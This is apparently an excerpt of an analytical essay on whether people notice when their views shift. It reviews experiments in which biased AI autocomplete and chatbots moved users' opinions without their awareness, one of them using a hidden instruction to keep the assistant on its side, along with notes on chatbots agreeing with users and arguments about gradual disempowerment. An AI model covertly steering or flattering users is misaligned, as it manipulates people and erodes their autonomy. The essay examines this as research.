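Someone who accepts a switched answer is wrong about what they said earlier, but their view of the issue need not have changed. In the American study, 94% of the people who filled in the paper form accepted and explained ratings that had been altered to be more moderate, but their overall ratings of the two candidates' competence did not differ from those of a comparison group. In a 2024 experiment, 80% of people accepted a reversed record of their view, but their later beliefs did not change. In both of the 2018 experiments, more than half of the accepted answers were back on their original side of the midpoint after a week.

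A person who accepts the record and adopts the view in it has changed without noticing, and the record looks like written proof that she always held that view. If she accepts the record but later answers as she originally did, she may make the opposite mistake and think she has changed her mind. Some people in the 2019 study made a similar mistake on the spot. In 29% of the corrections, they explained the mismatch by saying they had changed their minds since filling in the form, but corrected answers overall were on average within 10 points of the original ones.

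Bem's self-perception theory could explain why a false record sometimes changes people's views, since the record looks like evidence of what they think. But the theory doesn't predict when people will adopt the view and when they will only accept the record as their own answer. It would help to know what participants remembered of their original opinion after their answers had changed, but the 2018 experiments did not test this.

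## Do people notice when an AI system shifts their views?

The Lund researchers changed people's opinions by showing them answers they had never given. An AI writing assistant can have a similar effect more openly, by suggesting how to continue a sentence while the writer is still deciding what to say. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on this effect, with 2,582 people.

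In the first experiment, which Dolan describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people each wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, and could add them by pressing tab. The suggestions came from OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour standardised tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey about testing and, to disguise its purpose, several unrelated topics.

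People who saw the AI's suggestions supported testing more than those who wrote unaided, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The suggestions also had a larger effect than the list. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none, but they too ended up closer to the AI's position. This last comparison is less reliable because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. Those who accepted none may have disagreed from the start, in which case the real effect on them was larger than it looked, or they may have already agreed and had enough arguments of their own.

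For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while the control group did not.

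### Did the writers notice?

Roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan reports that most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* adds that participants tended not to notice that their thinking had changed, but the paper's abstract mentions only that they missed the suggestions' bias and influence. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people notice being influenced than about whether they notice their views changing. Someone could know that she had become more favourable to testing but attribute the change to the effort of writing the essay.

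Some of the people who denied any influence may have been right. If half the participants had moved by one point and the other half had not moved, the average shift would still have been half a point, and anyone in the second group who denied being influenced would have been right. A more direct test would compare only the people who denied being influenced with the control group. If the deniers had moved towards the AI's position on average, at least some of them must have been wrong.

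In the second experiment, the researchers told some people before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. They expected this to help, but neither message reduced the shift. Even someone who believes such a warning may not know how far to correct, because they don't know what they would have thought without the suggestions. The researchers now wonder whether warnings would work better next to the suggestions.

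Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design the experiments to show why attitudes changed. Participants may have adjusted their opinions to fit their essays, or inferred their opinions from them, as in the older essay experiments. The suggestions may also have brought one side's arguments to mind. People who accepted no suggestions could still have used those arguments in their own words, so their change in attitude does not rule out any of these explanations.

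An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a similar result. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest used a GPT-3-based assistant that argued either that social media is good or that it is bad. The assistant's position affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

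When a writer argued strongly for the other side, that assistant's next suggestion tended to follow the writer's opinion. The researchers therefore inserted a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to bring the model back to its assigned side. An ordinary assistant, without such an instruction, might have come to agree with the writer. These experiments show what a consistently biased assistant can do, but they don't reliably show how much ordinary autocomplete changes people's opinions.

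### Ten minutes with a chatbot that took no side

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could shift people's values without arguing for anything. Their questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of people and what matters to them. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The researchers divided the descriptions into three sets of 19 and used a different set after each of three dilemmas, so participants could not repeat their earlier answers. In a preliminary study with 100 people, scores from each set correlated closely with those from the full questionnaire (0.88 to 0.97).

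The questionnaire's values fall into four groups. Openness to change, which covers independence and new experiences, and self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, concern a person's own interests. Conservation, which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence, which includes care for others, concern relations with other people. The main result was a single score:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

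A score of zero means the person gives both sides equal weight. Someone who rates everything 5 gets the same score as someone who rates everything 3, because the score depends only on the difference between the two sides.

Each dilemma set personal goals against obligations to others. In one, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. Participants wrote advice for the first dilemma without AI, and all four groups' average scores were slightly below zero, between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second dilemma, the three groups that had discussed it with a chatbot were on the personal side. They differed from the control group by 0.37 to 0.51 times the usual spread of scores between people, a small to medium effect. More than half of the shift came from self-enhancement, meaning that people gave more importance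 to success and influence. They didn't report caring much less about others.

For each dilemma, the researchers combined answers from the three chatbots into one passage of about 350 words, which the control group read under the same "AI assistant" heading. The passage restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The difference between the groups is therefore the effect of having a conversation rather than reading AI-written text. But participants who talked to a chatbot had to send several messages and spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on this part of the study. The extra time thinking about the dilemma might have caused some or all of the shift, and a conversation with a friend might have had the same effect.

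By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the chatbot groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The control group's scores had risen by 0.11, so the difference closed partly because that group had also moved towards personal goals.

The researchers didn't ask participants whether they had noticed a change in their priorities. Participants did rate the AI on seven measures, including how likeable, intelligent and trustworthy it seemed. Among the 150 people who had talked with a chatbot, these ratings together explained 7.5% of the variation in how far their priorities moved. In a group of that size, seven ratings unrelated to the shift would be expected to explain nearly 5% by chance. People's opinion of a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how much it has affected them, although participants might have reported noticing a change if they had been asked.

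Participants would have found little in their own writing to alert them to the shift in their priorities. Their advice shared more words with their own chatbot conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. But the longest sequence of words shared by a participant's advice and conversation averaged fewer than two words, excluding common ones such as "the". The amount of wording a participant borrowed did not explain how far their priorities shifted.

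A shift that fades within minutes can still matter if someone makes a decision in the meantime. A woman who accepts a job in another city while her career seems unusually important to her will still have the job when her priorities return to normal. If she later asks herself why she took it, she may conclude that her career had always come first.

### Shifts that last longer

A chatbot that tries to persuade can have a longer-lasting effect. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people had five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgements. The judgements were still different two weeks later, while neutral chats produced no change. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This suggests that they did not recognise how persuasive the first one had been, but it is unclear what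 they meant by calling the neutral chatbot convincing, since it was not trying to convince them of anything.

A person can change these judgements about moral questions without changing the general priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured. But shifts in value priorities can also last for weeks. In a 2014 study by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, which did not involve AI, a 30-minute exercise in persuading oneself to care about others still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

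### When the AI does most of the moving

Both sides of a conversation can change position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had people debate one of 50 topics, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which always began on the opposite side. One version of GPT-4o had personal information about the participant, such as their occupation and general opinions, and another had none. A control group instead read a statement of the opposing view and could search the web. The analysis covered 259 people.

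The debates moved people's opinions hardly any further than the statement did. The model's position moved much more, usually towards the participant's. Afterwards, people judged how similar their position and the AI's had been at the start and at the end. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people saw the gap close by much less than it had. But they measured the actual gap on a five-point scale and the perceived gap on a nine-point scale, so the table shows each as a share of its scale's full length.

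| What people did | Actual narrowing of the gap | Perceived narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0% | 13% |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 44% | 42% |
| Debated the personalised chatbot | 47% | 49% |

On these figures, people who debated the AI estimated the narrowing about correctly. But the control group also thought the gap had narrowed, although on average it had not. Subtracting that error leaves a perceived narrowing of 29% for the standard chatbot and 36% for the personalised one, both below the actual figures. People may have somewhat underestimated the narrowing, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

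The questions about the starting gap come close to a test of memory. People who had debated the standard chatbot rated the similarity of the starting positions at about 3.5 on a scale from 1 ("very different") to 9 ("very similar"). Those who had read the statement rated it at about 2.5, although the actual disagreement had been just as large. This looks like consistency bias, since the debaters had ended up closer to the AI and remembered having started closer too. But the people who debated the personalised chatbot changed their views most, and their average rating was about 2.9, not clearly different from the readers'. The question also relied on memory of both the person's own view and the AI's, so the error could have been in either.

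Some people don't know which side an AI system has taken. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI-generated response. Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, and many of them had misunderstood what that position was. A person who makes this mistake might say the AI had persuaded her when she had moved away from its position.

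### Learning or drift?

A person who changes her mind about nuclear power after learning about reactor safety can give a reason for the change. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) examined whether conversations with AI change opinions the way informed discussion does. They compared the conversations with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then give their views again.

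Their experiment had 4,088 American participants and covered 65 proposals from four earlier polls, such as free public college for students who could not otherwise afford it. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic with one of six AI models, and the rest talked to one about travel. In the first group, average opinions on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls. The travel group showed no sign of this, so the content of the conversations probably caused the shift.

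This is some evidence of learning, but people can reach the same opinion for different reasons. A voter might support solar power more after weighing its costs, or because a chatbot repeated how popular it was. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a match with the polls does not show that people changed their minds in the same way. The polls had also reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, whereas the conversations left it almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that AI systems may be more inclined than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear. They did not test this, but it would fit the way GPT-4o gave ground in the debates.

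About 44% of the people who discussed a proposal with a model said talking to it had changed their views. More people seem to have recognised the AI's influence than in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps because they had set out to discuss a policy and could see the AI's arguments as separate from their own. A suggestion that appears while someone is writing a sentence is easier to mistake for their own idea. But the two studies asked different questions, and Hewitt and colleagues, like the surveys about political news, asked together whether people's views had changed and what had changed them.

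Here too, participants' ratings of a model were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. They found DeepSeek-V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures, but the models had nearly the same effect on opinions.

People who know that a conversation influenced them may still misremember what they thought before it. The students who read about spanking knew they had just read a persuasive text, but their recollections of their earlier attitudes still understated its effect by about two-thirds.

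Neither Hewitt and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues asked participants to recall their earlier answers. Both teams recorded answers before and after the conversation, so one more question would have let them calculate how much of the change people had missed. This would be simple for political opinions but harder for values, because each participant rated different descriptions each time and would have had to recall a general priority instead of a particular answer.

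### What happens after years of use?

Even studies with more than one session are short compared with the years over which values usually change. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received information from a survey they had filled in, and a third's had no personal information. People's views of how competent and useful the AI was, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use and less with personalisation.

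However, all three groups talked to a chatbot every day, so there was no comparison group without AI. Some of the change might have come from answering the same questions daily. Akbulut and colleagues also found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. That is closer to a change in how someone lives, but the study did not measure political or moral attitudes.

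A simple model shows what short experiments leave open. Suppose that each conversation shifts a person's priorities by *d* points, and that a share *k* of their accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. If neither number changes, the shift that they bring to each new conversation will eventually level off at:

lasting shift = *d* × *k* ÷ (1 − *k*)

The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured straight after a conversation was about 0.4 points. With *d* at 0.4, the result depends heavily on how much survives:

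| Share that survives until the next conversation | Lasting shift in points |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 1.60 |

At the third dilemma, the chatbot groups differed from the readers by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, suggesting that no more than about a fifth of the shift survived. But with 50 people in each group, the margin of error was roughly a quarter of a point either way, so half of it could have survived. The participants also answered the questionnaire again only minutes later, while many people go a day or more between conversations, which would give a shift more time to fade. If these results are a good guide, the shifts from occasional neutral conversations probably don't add up to much.

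The model could overestimate or underestimate how much people's views shift. People might get used to a chatbot's emphasis, so that each conversation moves them less than the one before. They might also act on a temporary shift, for example by choosing a more competitive job, and then change further because of the life they have chosen. A chatbot that tried to persuade them, like the one in the experiment by Teng and colleagues, might have effects that last much longer between conversations. The autocomplete experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the much newer models people use now may affect them differently.

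A study of real users over several years would have other problems. People who rely heavily on AI differ from those who avoid it, and both groups also grow older, change jobs and follow the news. To separate these influences from the effect of AI, researchers could randomly assign people to use or avoid it, but few would agree to avoid it for five years.

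## Could a whole population change without seeing it?

A person who suspects her views have drifted can compare them with her neighbours', but this won't help if theirs have drifted in the same direction. She can also ask whether society has changed. People might answer this better than questions about themselves, because they can draw on laws, news, films and other people's stories as well as their own memories.

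### How well do people judge change in their society?

Mastroianni and Dana (2022), in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, tested whether Americans know how public opinion has changed. According to Mastroianni's own account in Experimental History, *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, they asked 150 people to name topics on which American opinion had changed in the past 50 years. They then found 51 questions on such topics that pollsters had asked national samples at least ten years apart. A representative sample of 943 Americans each saw 20 of these questions and estimated how the public had answered in the earliest and latest years. For example, participants estimated what share of people had agreed in 1986 and in 2018 that children sometimes need a hard spanking.

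The average guess was significantly wrong on 49 of the 51 questions, even though random mistakes should largely cancel out when researchers average hundreds of guesses. People overestimated the change on 57% of the questions and underestimated it on 20%. On another 20% they got the direction wrong, which included seeing a change where there had been none and missing a change that had happened. For example, they thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, when it had fallen.

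Older people did no better than younger ones, even on questions about decades that only the older people had lived through. People on opposite sides of an issue also made similar mistakes, probably because they were drawing on similar information. A second study suggested that people relied on the assumption that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal. They overestimated change most on the questions they associated most strongly with being liberal or conservative.

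Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The accuracy of gist*, partly from the same data. They combined the guesses from Mastroianni and Dana's two studies with two other American data sets, for a total of 2,236 people. People in one of the added sets had also guessed percentages, while people in the second had said only whether support had gone up or down, and whether by a little or a lot. In all three data sets, the average perceived change on each issue correlated with the real change at 0.71 or 0.72. On average, 70% of the people who guessed that opinion had moved got the direction right.

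Both conclusions can be true because they answer different questions. Suppose support for three policies really rose by 2, 6 and 10 points, and people guess 9, 13 and 17. Every guess is 7 points too high, and a large enough survey will show that all three are significantly wrong. But people have ranked the changes correctly, and because every guess is off by the same amount, the correlation between guesses and reality is 1. Mastroianni and Dana tested the size of each guess, and about 370 people answered each question in their main study, enough to detect fairly small errors. Vartanova and colleagues tested whether larger guesses went with larger changes. They found a correlation of 0.71, which is high, but people's perceptions still account for only about half of the variation between issues.

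The 70% figure excludes people who guessed that opinion had stayed the same, which is the answer someone who had missed a change completely would give. This makes it less reassuring about unnoticed change than it sounds. Random guessing would also get 50% right, and people who simply assumed that America had become more liberal would do better than chance on most issues. Vartanova and colleagues reply that people could not use such a general assumption to work out which attitudes had changed quickly and which slowly. But the assumption that Mastroianni and Dana describe is stronger for some issues than for others, so it could produce at least part of the correlation. Comparing only issues that people regard as equally liberal would help to separate the two explanations.

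If people rely on such an assumption, they may judge familiar kinds of change fairly well and others badly. Rahman and colleagues found a shift towards personal goals and away from social ones after conversations with chatbots, which isn't clearly a move in either a conservative or a liberal direction.

### The argument that AI-driven drift could go unseen

Nobody can yet observe the effects of decades of AI use on a population's values. The case for thinking that people would miss such a change rests on five premises:

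1. The change is slow, so no particular year stands out.
2. Most people change in the same direction, so their neighbours offer no contrast.
3. Each person remembers their old attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were.
4. People who grow up later never knew the earlier norm.
5. AI shapes the media and conversations from which people work out how society has changed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its institutions through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. The paper treats beliefs, customs and art as competing to spread, somewhat as organisms do. Until now they have needed people to carry them, so customs that helped a community often spread, while those that badly damaged one tended to disappear with it. If AI systems can create culture, pass it on and eventually consume it too,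 a harmful idea could spread even if the people who hold it fare badly.

Kulveit and colleagues cite as an early example "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which can easily fall into the same behaviour. The behaviour spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. However, people noticed Sydney at once, and the publicity helped it spread.

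Kulveit and colleagues also consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that people might not stop it, mainly because companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could use their money to influence governments and public opinion, making it harder for people to use either against them. People could see this clearly and still fail to coordinate. Elsewhere, Kulveit and colleagues mention obstacles to seeing the problem. Economic growth might mask a loss of human influence, and researchers lack an outside reference point for measuring how well a culture serves people. But Kulveit and colleagues do not argue that people would fail to notice changes in their own values.

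*Memetic Capture* (2026) comes close to arguing this, and calls gradual cultural disempowerment "self-concealing". Culture forms the preferences people use to judge culture, so those whose preferences have changed may never feel they have lost anything. This is a good reason to expect little resistance, but the paper confuses approving of a change with failing to notice it. A man who has given up his parents' religion may feel no loss and still know that he once believed.

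Other papers concern whether people know what caused a change. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) warns that populations may slowly shift "without recognizing the source of change". It cites experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which people's small errors of judgement grew as they worked repeatedly with an AI system. The participants did not realise how much the AI had contributed. A population could likewise know that it had changed but blame schools, immigration or the economy. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) suggest that users are likely to miss both the change and its cause. But they offer this as part of a framework for future research, and their definition of drift already includes "often unnoticed".

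### Would the change be slow?

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change, because AI systems could produce and test many more ideas than people can, including more absorbing entertainment and more persuasive conspiracy theories. They worry that societies would have less time to develop what they call cultural "antibodies", the habits of suspicion people have slowly learned to apply to spam and online propaganda.

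People would probably notice a fast change more easily than a slow one. In the data that Vartanova and colleagues analysed, people were usually very good at guessing the direction in which an attitude had moved when it had changed a lot. They tended to underestimate the fastest changes but still noticed them. Small or slow changes are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed, whereas the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes partly from changes too fast for people to respond to. One could argue that AI will change some values quickly and others slowly, but the evidence for a rapid cultural upheaval can't also support the claim that nobody would notice it.

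Slowness matters mainly because a slow change takes a long time to amount to much, and in that time people's memories fade and many of them die as younger generations take their place.

### Would everyone change together?

People use AI to different degrees, and some refuse to use it. If it changes its users' values, a gap should open between their values and everyone else's. Two sisters who agreed about most things at 20 might argue at 50 about how much a person owes their parents, and wonder why they disagree.

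The gap between users and non-users might stay small because users influence the people around them. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues give the example of a family in which one member becomes more certain of political claims after discussing them with a chatbot, and the rest of the household gradually stops checking such claims. They have not measured how often this happens. Suppose users move by 10 points and the people around them pick up half of the change. The gap will be only 5 points, although everyone has moved by at least that much. Comparing users with non-users would then underestimate AI's effect on users by half.

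Even a large gap doesn't show whose values have changed. The sister who uses AI may think the other has become old-fashioned. People who already differ in age, education and religion can also attribute their disagreements to those differences.

It's also uncertain whether AI would push people in the same direction. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues point out that chatbots tend to agree with their users and adapt to them. A chatbot that strengthened whatever each person already thought would drive people apart, and they would still meet plenty of views to contrast with their own. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the opposite possibility, in which recommendation systems and language models keep reinforcing the same cultural traits until a culture becomes more uniform. Both could happen at once, because people might grow further apart on party politics, where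 they show a chatbot which views they want to hear, while growing more alike on subjects they never think to raise, such as how much weight to give their own career.

Religious communities that limit technology, people who speak languages that AI companies serve poorly, and countries with different AI systems could serve as comparison groups. Kulveit and colleagues think that opting out of AI will become harder as it handles more of social life. Still, a few thousand people who had kept the old values would be enough to show that others had changed, provided anyone took the comparison seriously and the group had not changed for other reasons.

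### Would people forget where they started?

Opinion about the Iraq war shows how consistency bias may affect a whole country. YouGov asked British people 21 times between March and December 2003 whether the decision to go to war was right, and on average 54% said it was. YouGov's *To many British people it now feels unimaginable that we ever supported* (2015) reports that only 37% said they had thought so at the time. By 2023, only 23% considered the war right, according to YouGov's *One in five Britons believe Tony Blair should be tried*.

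If we treat these three figures as the actual past, the recalled past and the present, the hidden share is about 55%. Support for the war may have been higher in 2015 than in 2023, which would make the real change smaller.

In the United States, faulty recall seems to have hidden almost all of the change. About 63% of Americans favoured sending ground troops to Iraq in February 2003, but in 2015 only 38% remembered having supported it, the same share that told the Pew Research Center in early 2014 that using force had been the right decision. Some respondents in 2015 had been children in 2003, but even among those aged 30 and over, YouGov found that only 41% remembered supporting it. More than half of Democrats had supported sending troops, and 19% said twelve years later that they had. Recall was much more accurate among Republicans, the only group in which a majority still thought the troops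 should have gone. In 2003, 84% of them had been in favour, and two thirds said in 2015 that they had been.

These comparisons are rough because the polls asked different people differently worded questions. Some people may also have remembered their support and preferred not to admit it to a pollster. But the errors are in the direction that individual studies would predict, and they did not cancel out across millions of people.

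We can see why by extending the earlier example of the man with a faint memory to a whole population. Suppose that everyone's rating of a policy has risen by the same amount, and that everyone estimates their old rating as he did. Their memories are typically wrong by 10 points, and they give their present view a weight of 0.8.

| Real rise in everyone's rating | Average rise that people notice | Share of people who get the direction right |
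|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 69% |
| 10 | 2 | 84% |
| 20 | 4 | 98% |

Random errors in memory typically shift one person's estimate of the change by 2 points. Averaging the estimates of 1,000 people reduces this error to about 0.06 points, but it doesn't correct the error they all make by relying too much on the present. After a true rise of 20 points, a survey would therefore give a precise but wrong estimate of 4.

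The average of many people's memories would still show the direction of the change. Even if the real rise were a single point and individuals did little better than chance at recalling its direction, the average remembered change among 1,000 people would almost certainly be above zero. Collecting people's memories could therefore reveal the direction of a drift that no one could detect alone. Even a slow change can also eventually grow large enough for most individuals to remember its direction. If a rating rose by one point a year for 40 years, and the typical error of memory had doubled to 20 points by then, 98% of people would still remember the right direction.

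Real people vary more than those in the example, who are also assumed to expect no change in any particular direction. Mastroianni and Dana's participants clearly expected society to have become more liberal, and they usually overestimated how far it had moved. People may therefore exaggerate society's change and underestimate their own. A woman whose views changed along with everyone else's might then believe she held the modern view before it was common.

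### Do the young know what came before?

A population can change its values even if none of its members changes their mind. Older people die and younger people with other values replace them, so nobody has a change of their own to notice. The younger people may also take the world they grew up in as normal, a problem known as a shifting baseline. For example, someone who begins fishing when cod are already scarce may mistake a further fall for the start of the decline.

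Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, found that people of different ages seem to think morality held steady until about the time they were born and has been falling since. They asked 387 Americans to rate how kind, honest, nice and good people were in different years. The average rating was 4.27 for 2021, the year of the study, 5.13 for the year the participant was born, and 5.14 for the year 20 years before that.

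Older people could correct such mistakes, but they may be unreliable, since older participants in Mastroianni and Dana's study were no more accurate than younger ones. Someone who supported the Iraq war and now remembers opposing it may sincerely tell her grandchildren that people like her were always against it. Young people can see that older people disagree with them today, but this is a weaker guide to the past if older people have already moved partway toward their views.

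Mastroianni and Gilbert's participants were also probably wrong that morality had declined. The researchers found 107 questions about how people behave, such as whether most try to be helpful, in surveys of about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. The answers hardly changed. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers.

Stable answers could hide a change if the whole population's standards had moved with it, which would be a response shift. Mastroianni and Gilbert give the example of Los Angeles residents who call the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, although there is far more of it in 2022. But most of the 107 questions were about fairly specific behaviour, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, and the answers to those did not change either.

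Complaints about moral decline would be a poor guide to whether a real one was happening, because people commonly believe that morals are declining. Surveys of more than 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019 included 177 questions about whether others had become less moral, and on 84% of the questions a majority said they had. The proportion of people who said so did not change detectably over those decades. If AI made people more self-interested, many would complain that everyone had become selfish, but people would have made much the same complaints anyway.

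### A large change that people noticed

Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 33% in 2003 to 49% in 2013. Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) reports that in the 2013 survey, 14% of the public said they had changed their minds and now supported it. Opponents made up 44% of the public, and nearly all of them (41% of the public) said they had always been opposed.

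Pew's figures allow a rough check on whether people recalled this correctly. Millennials, whom Pew defines as people born since 1980, grew from 9% of adults to 27% over the decade, and their support rose from 51% to 70%. Given the overall totals, support among everyone older must have risen from about 31% to 41%. If the new adults had held their generation's 2013 views from the start, their arrival would explain about 7 of the 16 points. The other 9 would have to come mostly from people who were already adults in 2003 changing their minds, and partly from the deaths of older opponents.

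People's own accounts fit this well. Even if the other 3% of the public who opposed same-sex marriage in 2013 had all turned against it, 14% said they had become supporters, so the net shift towards support would still be 11 points. Americans therefore reported at least as much change as the polls imply, unlike the people in the panel studies who had switched party. But only the totals match. Some people who said they had always been in favour may have been wrong, and some who reported a change may have changed before 2003.

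It is unclear why people remembered this change so much better than their support for the Iraq war, when both issues were in the news for years. Pew asked people whether they had changed their minds, which may be easier to admit than a past opinion that now looks bad. Those who had come to support same-sex marriage could also explain why. About a third said they knew someone who was gay, and others said they had thought more about the issue or that the world had changed. Their explanations may have been wrong, but having one gives people a reason to remember that they once thought differently.

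People also partly noticed the change in others. Vartanova and colleagues report that Americans correctly thought support for same-sex marriage had grown, but underestimated how much. Opposition to interracial marriage also fell further than people realised. In 1990, 40% to 50% of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the figure has since fallen below 10%.

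### What if AI shapes the evidence?

People rarely see public opinion directly, so they infer it from what they hear and from events. In 2015 the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. The ruling did not change people's own support for same-sex marriage, but it raised their estimates of how much other people supported it. They apparently took the ruling as evidence of public opinion, even though the judges are unelected.

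Vartanova and colleagues suspect that people reason similarly about guns. Americans have heard about many mass shootings and may assume that support for gun control has grown because it seems as if it should have. They get the direction of the change wrong as well as its size, and averaging their estimates can't correct the error because most of them have heard about the same shootings.

Errors about present opinion can be just as widespread. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports a survey of about 6,100 people. On average, they estimated that 43% of Americans worried about climate change, when the real figure was 66%. Depending on the question, 79% to 88% of respondents underestimated public concern or support for a policy.

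AI systems already choose much of what people see through recommendation algorithms, and people increasingly ask language models to summarise the news or explain the past. If these systems gave everyone the same mistaken impression of earlier attitudes, they would add a shared error to everybody's memory. In the example above, the average change that people notice would become:

average change noticed = (1 − *w*) × (real change − shared error)

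Here *w* is the weight on the present view, 0.8 in the example, and the shared error is how far everyone's memory has moved towards the present for the same reason. After a real rise of 5 points, a shared error of 5 would make people think nothing had changed, and an error of 8 would make them think the rating had fallen by 0.6 points. Relying too much on the present makes a change look smaller, but a shared error in the evidence can also hide the change completely or make it appear reversed. A larger survey would only make people more confident in the wrong answer.

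This could hide a large change only if the error were also large. An 8-point error would not reverse the direction of a 20-point change, and people who remembered the earlier period would have other evidence, such as their memory of an old argument with a friend. People born later have no such memories, so what they read or hear about the past could mislead them much more easily. The effect would also depend on whether different AI systems made the same mistake. If one described the past as more religious than it was and another as less, some of their errors would cancel out, and users might notice the disagreement.

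AI could also lead people to see a change that hasn't happened. Mastroianni and Dana's participants thought that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration had risen from 42% to 56%, when it had fallen from 42% to about 35%. In a later study, people thought Congress would be more justified in limiting immigration if support for doing so had risen as participants believed than if it had fallen as it actually did. They did not say that they would change their own views, but other research suggests that people are more likely to adopt a behaviour if they believe it is spreading. News written or selected by AI might therefore help to bring about a trend by exaggerating it. People would then know that society was changing, and might have believed it before it was true, but they wouldn't know that the reports had helped to cause it.

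## Can stored answers show what memory hides?

An answer that someone wrote down ten years ago stays the same when their opinion changes, so it is the best source for their actual past attitude. Of the numbers needed to calculate the hidden share, only the measure of that past attitude is one the person can't supply today. Researchers usually need a record made at the time, because warnings and small rewards have done little to correct people's memories, and people's impressions of how society has changed are often wrong too.

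### Diaries, panels and fresh samples

| Type of record | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Diary | One person's change of view, with the reasons they gave at the time | Changes in anything the writer did not mention |
| Panel study | Individual changes, including those that cancel out across the group | Changes caused by young people replacing old ones, unless the panel recruits new members |
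| Repeated surveys of fresh samples | The overall change in a population, including the effect of new generations | Individual changes that cancel out |

Diaries can preserve doubts and reasons that questionnaires don't cover. But few diarists write regularly about the same subject in the same terms, so their entries are hard to compare. Diarists may also never mention the values they take for granted. Years of saved chatbot conversations may provide a similar record, although the chatbot's replies will have influenced what the person wrote.

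Suppose half of a country supports a policy. Over ten years, 15% of the population switch from support to opposition, and another 15% switch the other way. Two surveys of fresh samples would find 50% support both times. Only a panel study, which questions the same people each time, could show that 30% had changed their minds and how many of them had noticed.

However, panels lose members. The study of American voters in 2016 lost 45% of its volunteers in eight months. If the people who drop out have changed more than those who stay, a panel will underestimate change. A panel that follows only its original members also misses the arrival of new generations. Smith, in *Is There Real Opinion Change?*, calls the replacement of older people by younger and better-educated ones the single most useful explanation of changes in American opinion.

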